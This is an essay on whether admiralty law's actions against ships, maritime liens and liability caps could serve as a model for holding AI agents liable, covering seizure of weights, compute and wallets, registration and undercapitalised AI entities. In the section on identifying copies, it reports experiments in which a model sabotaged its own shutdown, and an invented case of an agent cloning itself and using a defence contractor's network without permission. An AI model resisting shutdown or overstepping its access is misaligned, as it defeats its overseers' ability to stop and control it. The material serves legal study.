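# Limits of the ship analogy for AI liability

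## How a ship is sued, and the proposal to treat AI the same way

Admiralty law, which covers ships, cargoes and accidents at sea, is unusual in letting someone with a claim sue the ship itself. Lawyers call this an action in rem, a lawsuit against a thing, and a successful claim is paid from the value of that thing. An ordinary lawsuit is an action in personam, against a person or company whose entire assets can be used to pay the claim. Suing the ship is useful because ships move around while their owners are often somewhere else, and sometimes own them through several layers of companies.

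AI agents, programs that plan and act for long stretches without a human directing each step, could raise a similar difficulty. An agent might do harm when its owner has died or can't be found. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, suggests that courts could then treat the agent much as they treat a ship. To judge this suggestion, it helps to know what a court does with a ship and how lawyers interpret what it does, since they have long disagreed about that.

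### From collision to payout

Suppose a foreign company's freighter, carelessly steered, hits and sinks a fishing boat. The fishing boat's owner immediately acquires a maritime lien on the freighter, which is a claim attached to the ship that follows it even when it changes owner. Nobody has to register or announce the lien, which is why some lawyers call it a "secret lien" (Anderson, 2023, *The Sea Corporation*). If the company sells the freighter the next week, the lien remains even if the buyer has never heard of the collision.

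The claimant can do little with the lien until the freighter comes within reach of a court. When it next enters port, the claimant can ask the court to arrest it, which means seizing it as security for the claim or to sell it to pay the claim. Nobody may then move the freighter, so it earns nothing, and the owner usually wants it back quickly. The owner can get it released by providing other security. Nell (2009), in *The Interaction Between Admiralty and Insolvency Law*, lists the usual substitutes in Australian practice: a bail bond, a letter of undertaking, a guarantee, or cash paid into court. The claimant can ask for enough to cover a "reasonably arguable best case", with interest and legal costs, or for the value of the ship if that is lower. If the freighter is worth $10 million, the security would be $3 million if the fishing boat's owner could plausibly win $3 million in all, but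 $10 million if the claim came to $15 million. Judges set the amount quickly and on little evidence, and they tend to favour the claimant, who needs the court's permission to arrest the ship again if the amount turns out to be too small.

If the owner posts no security, the ship stays under arrest, and the court sells it if the claim succeeds. The buyer takes absolute title, free of all the old claims, according to the law review article *Admiralty Jurisdiction (Part 2)*. Those claims attach instead to the sale proceeds, and the court pays them in order of priority. Maritime liens come ahead of every land-based lien on the ship. Anderson explains that the newest maritime lien is paid first ("last in time, first in right"), the reverse of what most creditors ashore are used to. The company's ordinary creditors get whatever remains.

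To sue the foreign company in personam, the fishing boat's owner would have had to bring it before the court and might then have had to ask a foreign court to enforce the judgment. A freezing order can stop a defendant from moving assets in the meantime, but as Nell points out, it gives the claimant no priority over other creditors and little protection if the company goes bankrupt. The advantage of a personal suit is that it extends to everything the company owns, while a suit against the ship alone is limited to the ship's value.

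A claimant can sue both the ship and its owner. *Bring the vessel to court* (Corcione, 2013) traces a line of English cases, starting in 1892, in which an owner who came to defend the ship became personally liable as well. If the owner stayed away, the claimant could get only the ship. The UK Supreme Court's *Argentum Exploration Ltd v Republic of South Africa* (2024) concerned 2,364 bars of silver that sank with a steamship in 1942. The salvage company that raised them brought a claim in rem against the silver in 2019 and a claim in personam against its owner, the South African government, in 2020.

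In most suits against a ship, the owner appears in court to defend it, and a bank or insurer provides a guarantee. The sale of an unclaimed ship is the exception.

### Is the ship really the defendant?

Lawyers explain suits against ships in two ways. Under the personification theory, the ship is the wrongdoer and the defendant. Under the procedural theory, the defendant is the owner, and arresting the ship is a way to make the owner come to court.

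The personification theory is mainly American. In *The Palmyra*, an 1827 U.S. Supreme Court case, an American warship had captured an armed brig sailing under a Spanish privateering licence, and the government wanted to confiscate the brig for piracy. The brig's claimants objected that no court had convicted anyone. Justice Joseph Story answered that "the thing is here primarily considered as the offender", and that a case against a ship does not have to wait for a case against a person. The government did not get the brig, however, because the judges split on the facts. In *United States v. Brig Malek Adhel*, which the Court decided in 1844, the captain of a merchant brig from New York had attacked other vessels on what should have been an ordinary trading voyage. Everyone agreed that the owners had known nothing about the attacks, but they still lost the brig, though they got the cargo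 back.

The judges in these cases gave practical reasons for treating the ship as the offender. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in 1844 that admiralty judges do this "from the necessity of the case", because nothing else would adequately suppress the wrong or compensate the victim. The opinion also quotes Chief Justice John Marshall, who had acknowledged that inanimate matter cannot commit an offence but said that a ship acts through its crew and master. Both his case and the 1844 one were confiscations under a piracy statute, so they differ from a fishing boat owner's claim for damages. But the Court said that ships are liable for collisions too.

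English judges reached the opposite conclusion. Their leading case, *The Indian Grace (No. 2)*, began with a fire aboard a ship carrying munitions from Sweden to India. According to Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *Republic of India v India Steamship Co Ltd* (1997), the cargo's owners first sued in personam in India over the part that never arrived, then sued in rem in England over the whole cargo. An English statute bars a second suit between the same parties once a foreign court has given judgment. In October 1997 (the law reports list the decision under 1998), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the ship was not a different party from its owner.

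Lord Steyn, who gave the main speech, thought the idea of the ship as defendant was left over from a dispute between courts over jurisdiction. Cremean (2024), in *Liability In Rem without Liability In Personam*, sets out the history as Lord Steyn told it. The common law courts used to issue orders that stopped the Admiralty court from hearing cases against people. Those orders did not cover claims against ships, so admiralty lawyers had a strong reason to insist that the ship was the defendant.

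Neither theory fits every case. The procedural theory has trouble explaining why the buyer in the example above, who did nothing wrong and owes nothing personally, can still lose the freighter. Stewart (2011) reports in *Characteristics of the Admiralty Action in Rem* that courts in New Zealand, Australia and Singapore have questioned or departed from Lord Steyn's reasoning. The personification theory has hardly any followers outside the United States.

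The choice affects who gets paid. American courts will hold a ship liable even when its owner is not, for instance when the careless party was a company that had hired the ship. A 1974 Australian ruling allows a claim against a ship only if its owners are liable too, a rule Cremean wants discarded. An English case from 1893 is more generous to claimants because it lets a collision lien bind later owners, but the lien still arises only if the owners at the time of the collision, or their employees, were negligent.

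In the Cornell Law Review, Anderson examines what the arrangement did for people who invested in ships. Writers on company law usually credit the corporation with its own legal personality, limited liability, shares that owners can sell, and managers who run the business for them. The feature that is hardest to get any other way is entity shielding, which keeps a shareholder's personal creditors from seizing the firm's assets. Partners cannot arrange this by contract, because a contract does not bind creditors who never signed it.

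The maritime lien used property law to separate a ship's finances from its owners'. Liens ranked ahead of the owners' own debts, so someone who repaired or supplied a ship could rely on the ship and mostly ignore its owners' finances. Owners could sell their shares freely, a master ran the vessel, and the owners' losses generally stopped at the ship's value. Anderson finds no evidence that the business corporation descended from the ship, and the two developed this separation independently.

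The treatment of ships is encouraging for anyone who wants to build a legal person out of practical parts, because courts came close to doing so without a state charter or any theory about the ship's mind. But the result was narrow. Claimants could sue a ship in its own name, but a ship could not sue anyone, and in 1869 the Supreme Court refused to let a steamboat bring an appeal. Every one of these ships also had investors who had picked the master and wanted a profit.

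### The agent that outlives its owner

Leibo and colleagues ask readers to imagine an AI agent that finds its own funding and pays its own server costs. Its owner dies, but the agent keeps running and years later harms someone. It is then unclear whom the victim can sue. They say the same problem can arise with an agent built on open-source code from contributors all over the world, or one whose owner hides behind anonymous shell companies. They expect such cases to become common.

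Their answer borrows from admiralty law. A court could give judgment against the agent itself, then seize its operating capital or have its core software "arrested". To make this possible, they would grant such agents a form of legal personhood, which they understand as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately. An agent might have to pay damages without having the right to vote, and without anyone settling whether it is conscious. They define the agent as its accumulated history, data, tools and connecting code. They treat the underlying language model separately, since few companies can afford to train one and those companies are easy to identify. They also suggest that an official registration could serve some of the functions of a ship's hull.

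Leibo and colleagues consider the simpler alternative of requiring every AI to have a named human or corporate owner. They think this would fail just when a victim needed it, because owners can die or hide.

The parallel with ships holds up best for the owner who hides. A shell company with a valuable agent is in much the same position as a shell company with a valuable freighter: once a court has hold of the asset, whoever wants it back has to come forward. With a dead owner that pressure is gone. Nobody posts security, and the claimant is left with the sale, the exceptional ending in shipping. (Death alone rarely leaves property without an owner, since it normally passes to heirs or to the state, so truly ownerless agents may be rarer than the proposal assumes.)

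An AI agent acting alone also has no crew. Marshall could speak of an offence by a ship because a crew steered it, and American courts that hold a ship liable but not its owner still look for negligence by whoever was lawfully in charge. For an agent acting alone, a court would need a standard for carelessness by software, which the ship cases do not supply.

### Does it matter that ships are not persons?

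Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, object that suing a ship never made it a legal person. They point to cases such as *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*, from 1828. Nobody supposed that the casks had rights or duties. The court had the wine within its reach, the owner was missing or unknown, and proceeding against the wine let the court bind everyone with an interest in it. Their larger worry is that rulings will contradict each other if the law blurs the distinction, found in most legal systems, between subjects, who hold rights and duties, and objects, which do not.

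This account of English law is close to Lord Steyn's. It seems too hasty for American law, because American courts do hold ships liable when no owner is. But the objection looks right that being liable falls well short of being a person in any full sense, as an 1869 case involving a steamboat showed.

Leibo and colleagues can dismiss part of this objection, because they say they are not interested in what a person really is, and a procedure that works against absent shipowners works whatever lawyers call it. But the objection changes what the ships are evidence for. If a court can take an absent owner's freighter without making it a person, it could presumably take an absent owner's AI agent, or the money in the agent's account, in the same way, and personhood would add nothing to the seizure. Personhood might add something where there is no owner, because somebody or something then has to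 count as the holder of the money, but ship law offers the least precedent for that situation.

So "treat AI like a ship" is really several proposals, and a legislature could adopt one without the others. The model has three parts.

- **The seizable asset** is a thing of value that a court can hold and sell. French law manages with this part and no ship-as-defendant: Corcione notes that civil law countries have no action in rem, yet a French court may arrest a ship over any claim against its owner.
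- **The cap** is a rule that lets the owner limit the total bill for an accident, traditionally to the value of the ship. Roman law had something similar for a slave who traded with a fund set aside by the owner, and who remained the owner's property throughout. The owner's liability stopped at the value of the fund.
- **The separate defendant** is something a claimant can sue in its own name, even when no owner is liable or known. An American ship comes near to this. So does a company with an empty bank account, which anyone can sue and which has nothing to seize.

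## What a court could seize when the defendant is software

Arrest works because of a few facts about ships. A freighter is one object, so it is usually clear what the lien covers. It earns money by visiting ports, which brings it within reach of courts. It can be in only one place, so the owner cannot use it while a court holds it. If the court sells it, somebody will buy it. A bank had two cruise ships arrested in the Bahamas in February 2022, and by June a court-ordered sale had raised $128 million, as Horton reports in *The Arrest News* (2025), a newsletter for lawyers who arrest ships.

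A ship without a crew keeps all of these features, though it is harder to arrest. Batini lists the difficulties in the same newsletter. Court officers usually hand the papers to the master, but there is no master. The controls may be locked or encrypted, and the people steering may be in another country. Batini suggests serving the papers on the remote control centre and developing electronic arrest orders. The ship is still in the harbour while lawyers resolve these problems, whereas an AI agent may never have to come near a court.

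### Five possible targets

A claimant could ask a court to take any of five things connected with an AI agent. The weights have two rows in the table because some developers publish them and others keep them secret. The last row, on licences, mostly concerns laws that nobody has passed yet, since few agents need a licence today.

| Target | Does seizure stop the AI? | Does it pay the victim? | Who else suffers? |
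|---|---|---|---|
| One instance | Only that copy | Rarely | Whoever was using it |
| Open weights | No | No | Almost nobody |
| Closed weights | Yes, if the court gets every copy | Possibly a great deal | Every customer of the model |
| Computers | Until the agent restarts elsewhere | Up to their resale value | Anyone sharing the machines |
| Money or crypto wallet | If the agent can no longer pay for computing | Up to the balance | Anyone whose money is mixed in |
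| Licence to operate | Where others check for it | Only if someone can buy it | People who rely on the agent |

The instance is the closest thing to the wrongdoer, but it is a much poorer target for seizure than a ship. A court could order the hosting company to pause it and save its records, which might be useful as evidence, but anyone with the same files could start another. The agent's history and data might be worth something to a buyer, especially if they included a customer list. But the buyer would want assurance that nobody had kept a copy, which a court could hardly give.

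Open weights would be even less useful to seize. Anyone can download them, so nobody would bid for them at auction. Copies also exist on computers in many countries, so the owner could replace a seized copy for free.

Closed weights can be very valuable, so arresting them would put pressure on the developer. It would also cut off every customer of the model because of what one agent did, as if a court arrested every ship built to the same design because of what one ship did. Auctioning the weights would be risky too. Much of their price depends on secrecy, and the developer might have a backup. The highest bidder might also want a powerful model for something dangerous, and would be free to remove its safeguards. The developer would presumably offer security long before an auction. But a developer with valuable secret weights is generally a known company with money, so the claimant can sue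 it in personam without arresting anything.

The computers an agent runs on are the closest equivalent to a ship's hull. They have a physical location, a court officer can unplug them, and they can be resold. If the agent's missing owner bought the machine it runs on, seizing that machine would be quite close to an ordinary ship arrest, at least until the agent restarted from a backup.

Many agents run on rented machines that also serve the hosting company's other customers, so seizing a machine could disrupt their work too. It may also be hard to say which machine to take, because a single conversation with a language model can move between chips in different parts of the world (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, *How to Count AIs*, 2026). A court would do better to order the hosting company to stop running the agent. *How to Count AIs* treats control over computing power as one of the law's best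 ways to control AI, since an AI cannot run without it. Such an order would stop the harm, but it wouldn't raise any money for the victim.

### Which copy did it?

Before a court can seize an AI, it has to identify it, and AIs can copy themselves, split, merge and vanish, so it may be unclear how many there are. Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification connects an AI's actions to a human who can answer for them. "Thick" identification tells AI agents apart by finding the groups of running software that pursue the same goals. An ordinary lawsuit against an owner needs only thin identification, but a court also needs thick identification if the AI itself is supposed to answer for the claim.

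In one invented case, a householder lets an AI agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and brings in a cluster of small open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The small agents shut down long ago, and nobody recognises the instance that approved the change.

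It is hard to say what a lien on software would attach to. A maritime lien survives the sale of the ship, but under an English case from 1963 that Shanker quotes, also in *The Arrest News*, it ends if the ship is lost before arrest. Shipowners do not normally destroy a ship to avoid a repair bill, but ending a software instance is free and routine, so a lien on an instance could easily be lost.

The law could extend the lien to every copy, but it would then cover copies that played no part in the harm. Many countries allow the arrest of a sister ship, one with the same owner as the ship that gave rise to the claim, but that rule doesn't help when no owner can be identified. The law would also need a rule for an agent that passed half its memory to one successor and half to another.

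Whether seizing the wrong copy matters depends on the copies' goals. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna will not change Betty's behavior. But if both twins are content as long as either of them succeeds, Anna will happily give Betty all her property and then confess to what Betty did. The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

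There is a little evidence on whether seizing one copy of an AI would influence the others. Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often after reading that the computer held their only copy. They take this to suggest that some models care about their copies. A change of prompt is weak evidence for that, but if Arbel and colleagues are right, seizing one copy would put little pressure on the others. An agent with copies elsewhere might lack a shipowner's reason to come to court, which is to get the seized property back.

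The number of agents that caused the harm becomes a legal problem only when there is no known company running them to sue. Suppose several hundred agents, all run by one well-known company, together damaged another firm's computers. Picking out one agent to arrest would be absurd, and also unnecessary, because the firm could sue the company that ran them.

### Where is a crypto wallet?

Money is the obvious target for a victim who wants compensation. A bank will freeze an account if a court with power over the bank orders it to. Cryptocurrency is harder to seize because anyone who knows the private key, a very long number, can move the coins, and a key is as easy to copy as weights. The claimant would hope to find the coins at an exchange, a company that holds them for customers and can obey a court order. Seizing the money may also stop an agent that pays for its own servers, although an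 agent that keeps little in its account would lose little.

An American state court also needs jurisdiction, meaning legal power over the dispute, and the presence of property in the state is not always enough to provide it. In *Shaffer v. Heitner* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a case against property is really a case about people's interests in it, so those people must have enough of a connection with the state to make the suit fair. Michalski's *How to Sue a Robot* (2018) applies this rule to a robot that drives around Montana and causes a highway accident. The robot's presence would not by itself give Montana's courts jurisdiction, and its owner may never have planned to do anything in Montana, because the robot chose the route. Michalski wants a new doctrine of jurisdiction "in robotam" to fill the gap. A wallet raises a further problem, because no one can say with confidence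 where it is.

In *Timoria LLC v. Chaib Anis*, Laster (2025), a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, had to decide where a cryptocurrency is located. One of the named defendants was "1064.944 ETH", an amount of the currency Ether then worth about $3.7 million. An online casino organised in Curaçao had found 22 suspicious transfers to a single address and blamed two former customer support agents, one in Saudi Arabia and one in Algeria. The day after discovering the transfers, the casino assigned its claims to a Delaware company that it owned, which asked the Delaware court to freeze the Ether.

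Laster decided that the Ether was located at its owner's home, which was Delaware because the Delaware company now claimed to own it. Laster also considered other locations. One was wherever the private key is, but the key is just as intangible as the coins and may be in an online wallet. Another was wherever a computer stores a copy of Ethereum's public ledger, which would put the coins in thousands of places at once. Laster called that implausible, without ruling it out for every case.

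Laster dismissed the company's suit anyway. Delaware had not created Ether, and the two men had no warning that they might have to defend themselves there, so the coins' location did not make the suit fair.

This was one state judge's ruling on a claim to stolen property. The rule that coins are located at their owner's home suits a theft victim, who says the coins are still theirs. It is much worse for someone injured by an AI agent, who never owned the agent's money. The rule would locate that money at the home of the missing owner, or nowhere if there is no owner. The opinion also contains a more promising exception. Laster thought the result could be different if no other court could give relief, and mentioned a 2022 Singapore case over a digital collectible in which the defendant was known only by an online alias. The Singapore court accepted jurisdiction after the claimant argued that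 no other forum was appropriate. A victim of an ownerless agent could make the same argument.

Domain names are a more encouraging precedent. Under a 1999 amendment to US trademark law, a trademark owner can sue an infringing domain name in rem when the person who registered it is beyond the court's jurisdiction or cannot be found. A domain name also has a location that courts can identify. A federal appeals court held in 2010 that a domain name is located where the registry, the organisation that keeps the master list, is located, and that it can also be located where the company that sold the registration is.

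So American courts already proceed against a purely digital thing whose owner is missing. They can do this because an organisation with a known address controls the list and will carry out the order. But the court can only cancel the name or transfer it to the trademark owner, and an in rem suit under the statute brings no damages. That may satisfy someone whose complaint is about the name itself, but not someone who needs money for hospital bills.

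### Software that nobody controls

Tornado Cash is a set of programs on the Ethereum network that pools users' deposits to hide where the money came from. Its developers originally kept the power to change the pool programs, but they permanently gave it up in 2020 in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. Two years later, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen cryptocurrency.

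Six users sued and won in November 2024 in the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Willett (2024), in *Van Loon v. TREA*, reasoned that property must be capable of being owned, and that an owner can normally keep other people out. Nobody could switch off the unchangeable programs or keep anyone from using them. The programs had kept running despite the sanctions, and the North Korean hackers could still use them to retrieve their funds.

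The court was interpreting the word "property" in a sanctions statute, so its decision does not bind a judge deciding whether to seize an AI agent. The law firm BCLP also notes, in *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, that the reasoning would not seem to cover software that a group still controls. Software that has no current owner could also still be owned. For example, when an agent's owner dies, someone could take over its passwords and hosting account.

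But the Tornado Cash case is awkward for the ship analogy, which is supposed to help most when nobody can be held responsible for the software. Here the court found no property because nobody had any control over the software. Most AI agents are easier to stop than Tornado Cash, because they run on particular computers that somebody has to pay for.

Courts can also be strict about physical machines. The Federal Court of Australia's *Guardian Offshore AU Pty Ltd v Saab Seaeye Leopard 1702* (2020) concerned the arrest of an underwater robot used for work on subsea pipelines. As Carey explains in *Can a Remotely-Operated Underwater Vehicle (ROV) Be Arrested?*, the robot stayed tethered to a larger vessel, and a pilot on that vessel steered it. Such robots can be valuable enough to be worth arresting, according to *Of Ships and Sea Rovers* (2020), a post on IISTL's shipping law blog.

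Australian law defines a ship as a vessel of any kind "used or constructed for use in navigation by water". The court decided that the robot was not a ship, set aside the arrest and dismissed the case. A different robot could still be a ship. According to the law firm Holding Redlich, a Singapore judge later considered the Australian ruling but found that a different structure, the *Eco Spark*, was a ship, partly because it could retract the supports that held it in place.

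The Australian case shows that the power to arrest depends on the words of a statute. If a machine that moves through the sea can fall outside those words, a computer program certainly will, so a legislature that wants courts to arrest AI agents will have to pass a law allowing it. The company was in possession of two robots, and the parties also disputed whether the one under arrest was the one named in the warrant.

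### A registered title in place of a hull

Leibo and colleagues compare an agent that copies itself and obtains new credentials to a "phoenix company", which reappears under a new name to escape its debts. A court can seize a ship because it is a physical asset, and they propose creating an equivalent asset for agents by law. An agent would need a registration certificate before it could do business, and a court could seize the registered title, which is the agent's right to operate in the economy.

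The registrar could check the agent's code and its operator's identity. It could also require a stake, which is money the agent forfeits if it breaks the rules. Permanent records would show which agent had created which, so that a clone could not be registered as a new agent. Someone whose agent had lost its title might be allowed to start new ones only on probation. In another version of the scheme, supervisors and organisations must vouch for agents and share the penalties if something goes wrong.

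A title of this kind would be much easier to locate than a wallet. The state that created it could declare by statute that it was located there, as Delaware does with shares in its companies. Laster contrasts such state-made property with Ether and accepts that the location of state-made property can be enough to support some lawsuits, mainly disputes about the property itself, such as who owns it. An injury claim is different because it isn't about the title. The shares in *Shaffer* were also located in Delaware by statute, but the Supreme Court did not let the plaintiff use them to force company directors to answer an unrelated claim there. A registration law would probably have to make applicants agree in advance to be sued over harm done by their agents.

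Paying the victim is a bigger problem. A court can sell a ship, but Leibo and colleagues suggest making agents' identities non-transferable, so that a bad reputation stays with the agent that earned it. If the title is tied to that identity, a court can cancel it but cannot auction it. This seems a sensible way to keep agents honest, but compensation would then have to come from the stake, and the amount a victim could recover would depend on its size.

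If an agent is never registered, and its owner hides behind a shell company, uses open weights, rents computers and pays in cryptocurrency, a court has no title to cancel and no stake to forfeit. The creation records do not help either, because nobody has to report copying a file. Leibo and colleagues would treat such an agent much as medieval courts treated outlaws. Registered agents would refuse to deal with it to avoid penalties themselves, and the law might let others seize its assets without liability. The companies behind the main language models would check credentials and turn it away.

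That last check does not work for open weights, which the owner can run without the developer's permission. The agent still needs computers and a way to spend its money, so the scheme depends on hosting companies and exchanges checking for registration, including those in countries that do not require it. A court can still arrest an unregistered freighter because it is a physical object.

Registration would help most when an agent's owner registered it and later died, because the title and the stake would outlast the owner. Owners who want to hide are the least likely to register, so a claimant against them would still have to find a machine or an exchange account to seize.

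## Liability caps, empty defendants and the incentive to take care

Even when a court can seize something, it may be worth far less than the harm. Shipping law sometimes creates this shortfall deliberately by letting shipowners cap their liability. The same shortfall can arise without any special law when the defendant is an AI agent or a small company with little money. Either way, victims are not fully compensated, and someone who will never pay for most of the harm has less reason to prevent it.

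### How the cap works

The American cap dates from 1851. The U.S. Code's *General limit of liability* now sets it at the value of the ship plus "pending freight", roughly what the ship earns on that voyage. The ship is valued after the accident, according to the UK P&I Club's *US Limitation of Liability Act (46 USC section 183)*. If an accident reduces a ship's value from $50 million to $20 million, the victims can therefore recover at most $20 million plus the freight, and if the ship sinks, they may recover little except the freight.

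Congress softened this rule for deaths and injuries. Owners of most seagoing cargo ships must make at least $420 per ton available for those claims, or $42 million for a ship of 100,000 tons. This minimum doesn't apply to some vessels, including tugs, tankers and fishing boats.

To use the cap, the owner sets up a fund and gets a court order that brings every claimant into one case. The owner must also prove the loss happened without its "privity or knowledge", meaning roughly that the company's management neither shared in the fault nor knew about it. In claims for death or injury, whatever the master or the owner's manager knew by the start of the voyage counts as the owner's knowledge.

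Many other countries follow a 1976 convention and its 1996 protocol, which base the cap on the ship's size. The IMO's *Convention on Limitation of Liability for Maritime Claims (LLMC)* gives the limits in force since 2015. (The IMO is the United Nations shipping agency.) They are in SDR, an International Monetary Fund unit worth somewhat more than a dollar. For property damage by a 100,000-ton ship, the sum works out like this:

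| Part of the tonnage | Rate | Amount (million SDR) |
|---|---|---|
| First 2,000 tons | Flat sum | 1.5 |
| Next 28,000 tons | 604 SDR per ton | 16.9 |
| Next 40,000 tons | 453 SDR per ton | 18.1 |
| Last 30,000 tons | 302 SDR per ton | 9.1 |
| Total | | 45.6 |

A separate limit for deaths and injuries is twice as high, at 91.2 million SDR. These sums stay the same if the ship sinks. They are also much harder to get around than the American cap, and the IMO calls the system "virtually unbreakable". An owner loses the right to limit its liability only on proof that it personally meant to cause the loss, or acted recklessly while knowing that the loss would probably follow.

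### The Dali and the Baltimore bridge

On March 26, 2024, the container ship Dali lost power and hit the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which collapsed, killing six construction workers. The ship's owner, Grace Ocean, and its manager, Synergy Marine, asked a federal court to cap their total liability at about $43.7 million, the Dali's estimated value after the accident, according to the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators* (2026). Maryland objected that Synergy did not own the ship, but Judge James Bredar let Synergy seek the cap too, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Allows Dali Manager’s Bid to Limit Liability for Baltimore Bridge Collapse* (2026).

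The companies have since agreed to pay about $2.7 billion, or 62 times the cap, in three settlements. Maryland settled for $2.25 billion in May 2026. Chesapeake Bay Magazine's *MD Settles with M/V Dali Owner in Key Bridge Collapse* lists the two earlier settlements, $101 million with the federal government and $350 million with the bridge's insurer. Under the Maryland deal, the companies could get some of their money back. They also settled the death and injury claims. Bredar then postponed the trial over the cap, as reported in Riviera's *Dali civil trial postponed amidst late hour settlements*, so no court has decided whether the companies were entitled to it.

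The question could still matter for the few claims that remain. Baltimore's lawyers argue that a criminal conviction would rule out the cap, according to The Maritime Executive's *Dali Civil Trial Delayed to Consider Legal Issue After Most Claims Settle*. Synergy has pleaded not guilty, and its criminal trial is due in October 2027.

Most of the other late claims failed for a different reason. *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy* (Simpson, 2026) describes Bredar's August 25 ruling, which applied a 1927 Supreme Court case. Under that case, people can recover economic losses from such an accident only if it also damaged their own property. Longshoremen who lost work and companies that paid more for shipping got nothing, while the city can still seek damages for a broken water main. Courts apply similar rules on land, and these could matter a great deal for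 AI because faulty software often makes people lose business without damaging their property.

The law might have let the companies off with $43.7 million, but they paid far more, presumably because they thought they could lose the cap. Federal investigators had traced the blackout to one loose wire and called the disaster entirely preventable. The companies also had a discouraging precedent. The Maritime Executive's *Victims’ Families Settle on the Eve of the Dali Civil Trial* recalls that Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, tried to limit its liability to about $27 million and ended up agreeing to pay $1.4 billion. In a very large American disaster, the cap seems to give companies leverage in settlement talks more than it limits what they pay.

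The settlements were possible only because there was money beyond the ship. Maryland says it examined the companies' resources, including their insurance limits, and took as much as it thought it could get. An uninsured AI agent with a small bank balance could not have paid more than that balance, with or without a cap.

Copying the American formula for AI would be a mistake. An agent that has just caused a scandal may be worth nothing, and a cap set at its value after the accident would then leave victims with nothing. A formula based on size, like the international one, would make more sense, and a legislature could measure size by spending on computing or by number of users. The knowledge test would also have to count what a developer should have found out, as well as what it knew. Otherwise developers who test their models thoroughly would be more likely to lose the cap, because they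 learn about more faults.

### Why a poor defendant takes less care

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed what happens when people can cause more harm than they can pay for. Suppose the law makes an injurer pay for any harm it causes, whether or not it was careless. The injurer chooses how much to spend on care, x, so as to minimise

x + p(x) × min(H, A)

Here p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as spending on care, x, rises. H is the harm, and A is the most that the injurer can lose. The last term is the smaller of H and A, because nobody can collect more than the injurer has. A legal cap on liability lowers A in the same way that a lack of assets does.

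Suppose an accident would cost $100 million, and spending $4 million on care cuts its probability from 10% to 2%. Expected harm falls from $10 million to $2 million, so society saves $8 million by spending $4 million. An injurer with only $30 million can't pay more than that, so its expected liability falls from $3 million to $0.6 million. Spending $4 million would save it only $2.4 million, so it takes no care.

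| Most the injurer can lose | Expected cost without care | Expected cost with care | Does it take care? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | $3 million | $4.6 million | No |
| $60 million | $6 million | $5.2 million | Yes |
| $100 million | $10 million | $6 million | Yes |

Taking care is worth the cost to the injurer once it has more than $50 million at stake. An injurer therefore does not always need enough money to cover the whole loss to have a reason to take care. The $60 million company has that reason, although its victims would still be $40 million short after an accident. The threshold is $50 million only because care in this example is all or nothing. If the injurer could buy care in small amounts, it would usually buy less as its assets fell.

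Making the injurer liable only for carelessness helps a little. The $60 million company would then owe nothing if it had spent the $4 million on taking care. A potential injurer would compare that $4 million with 10% of its assets, so anyone with more than $40 million in assets would take care. But a court would need a standard for carelessness by software, and none exists.

Limited assets also encourage people to do risky things that they should not do at all (Shavell 2005). If the activity in the example earns $5 million but costs society $6 million even with proper care, nobody should do it. The injurer with $30 million will still do it, carelessly, because he expects to pay $3 million and keep $2 million as profit.

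None of this applies to a defendant who can pay in full. The leading AI developers have assets that would far exceed the harm from most accidents. The problem mainly concerns small deployers, shell companies and agents with no money behind them. It affects the richest developers only if the harm is catastrophic, such as a pandemic, which no company could pay for.

### A thousand small companies

Giving AI systems legal personality could create many more defendants without money. In a November 2026 paper on this problem, Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank treats AI personhood as a grant of limited liability and asks when such a grant is compatible with efficient care. The paper's abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026).

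Because AI entities cost almost nothing to create, an owner can limit liability by putting each agent in its own entity. Suppose the law requires each entity to hold $50,000. If an owner with twenty agents puts them all in one company with $1 million, a victim who suffers $1 million of harm can recover in full. If the owner instead splits the agents and the money among twenty entities, the victim can reach only $50,000, and 95% of the harm goes uncompensated even though the owner has complied with the capital requirement.

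Many entities run on the same underlying model, so one defect can make them all fail together. Suppose 1,000 entities have $50,000 each, or $50 million in all. If ten of them cause unrelated accidents costing $1 million apiece, a shared insurance fund could easily pay the $10 million. If a defect in the model makes all 1,000 cause such an accident, the loss is $1 billion, and the entities can pay only 5% of it, however they share the cost.

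The developer is the one who could have prevented the defect, but Zucca finds that developers bear only a small fraction of such harm under current liability rules. The paper compares this to securitisation, in which a bank bundles loans and sells them to investors. The developer corresponds to the bank and the victims to the investors, except that the victims cannot price the risk they carry. Securitisation rules commonly require the seller to keep at least 5% of the risk, a figure unrelated to the 5% above. Zucca concludes that a developer would have to bear nearly all of the loss that deployers cannot pay, and the full harm if nobody could observe its safety work.

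In the example, the deployers leave $950 million unpaid. A developer liable for 5% of that would owe $47.5 million, whereas under Zucca's standard it would owe nearly all of the $950 million.

Ordinary capital rules might not reward companies for making rare failures less likely. Insurance regulators often require a company to hold enough capital to survive 99.5% of possible years. A shared defect with a 1 in 300 chance of causing disaster each year falls in the remaining 0.5%. If that defect is the only serious risk, making the disaster less likely does not reduce the capital the company must hold.

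Zucca would make three changes. Entities under common control would be liable for one another's debts. Developers would be liable for harm from defects in their models, and would hold capital to pay for it. Regulators would judge capital rules by whether they encourage care as well as whether they prevent bankruptcy. The first change deals with the owner who splits twenty agents into twenty entities. It does much less about a shared defect, because every victim would then be competing for the same $50 million, so developer liability is essential in that case.

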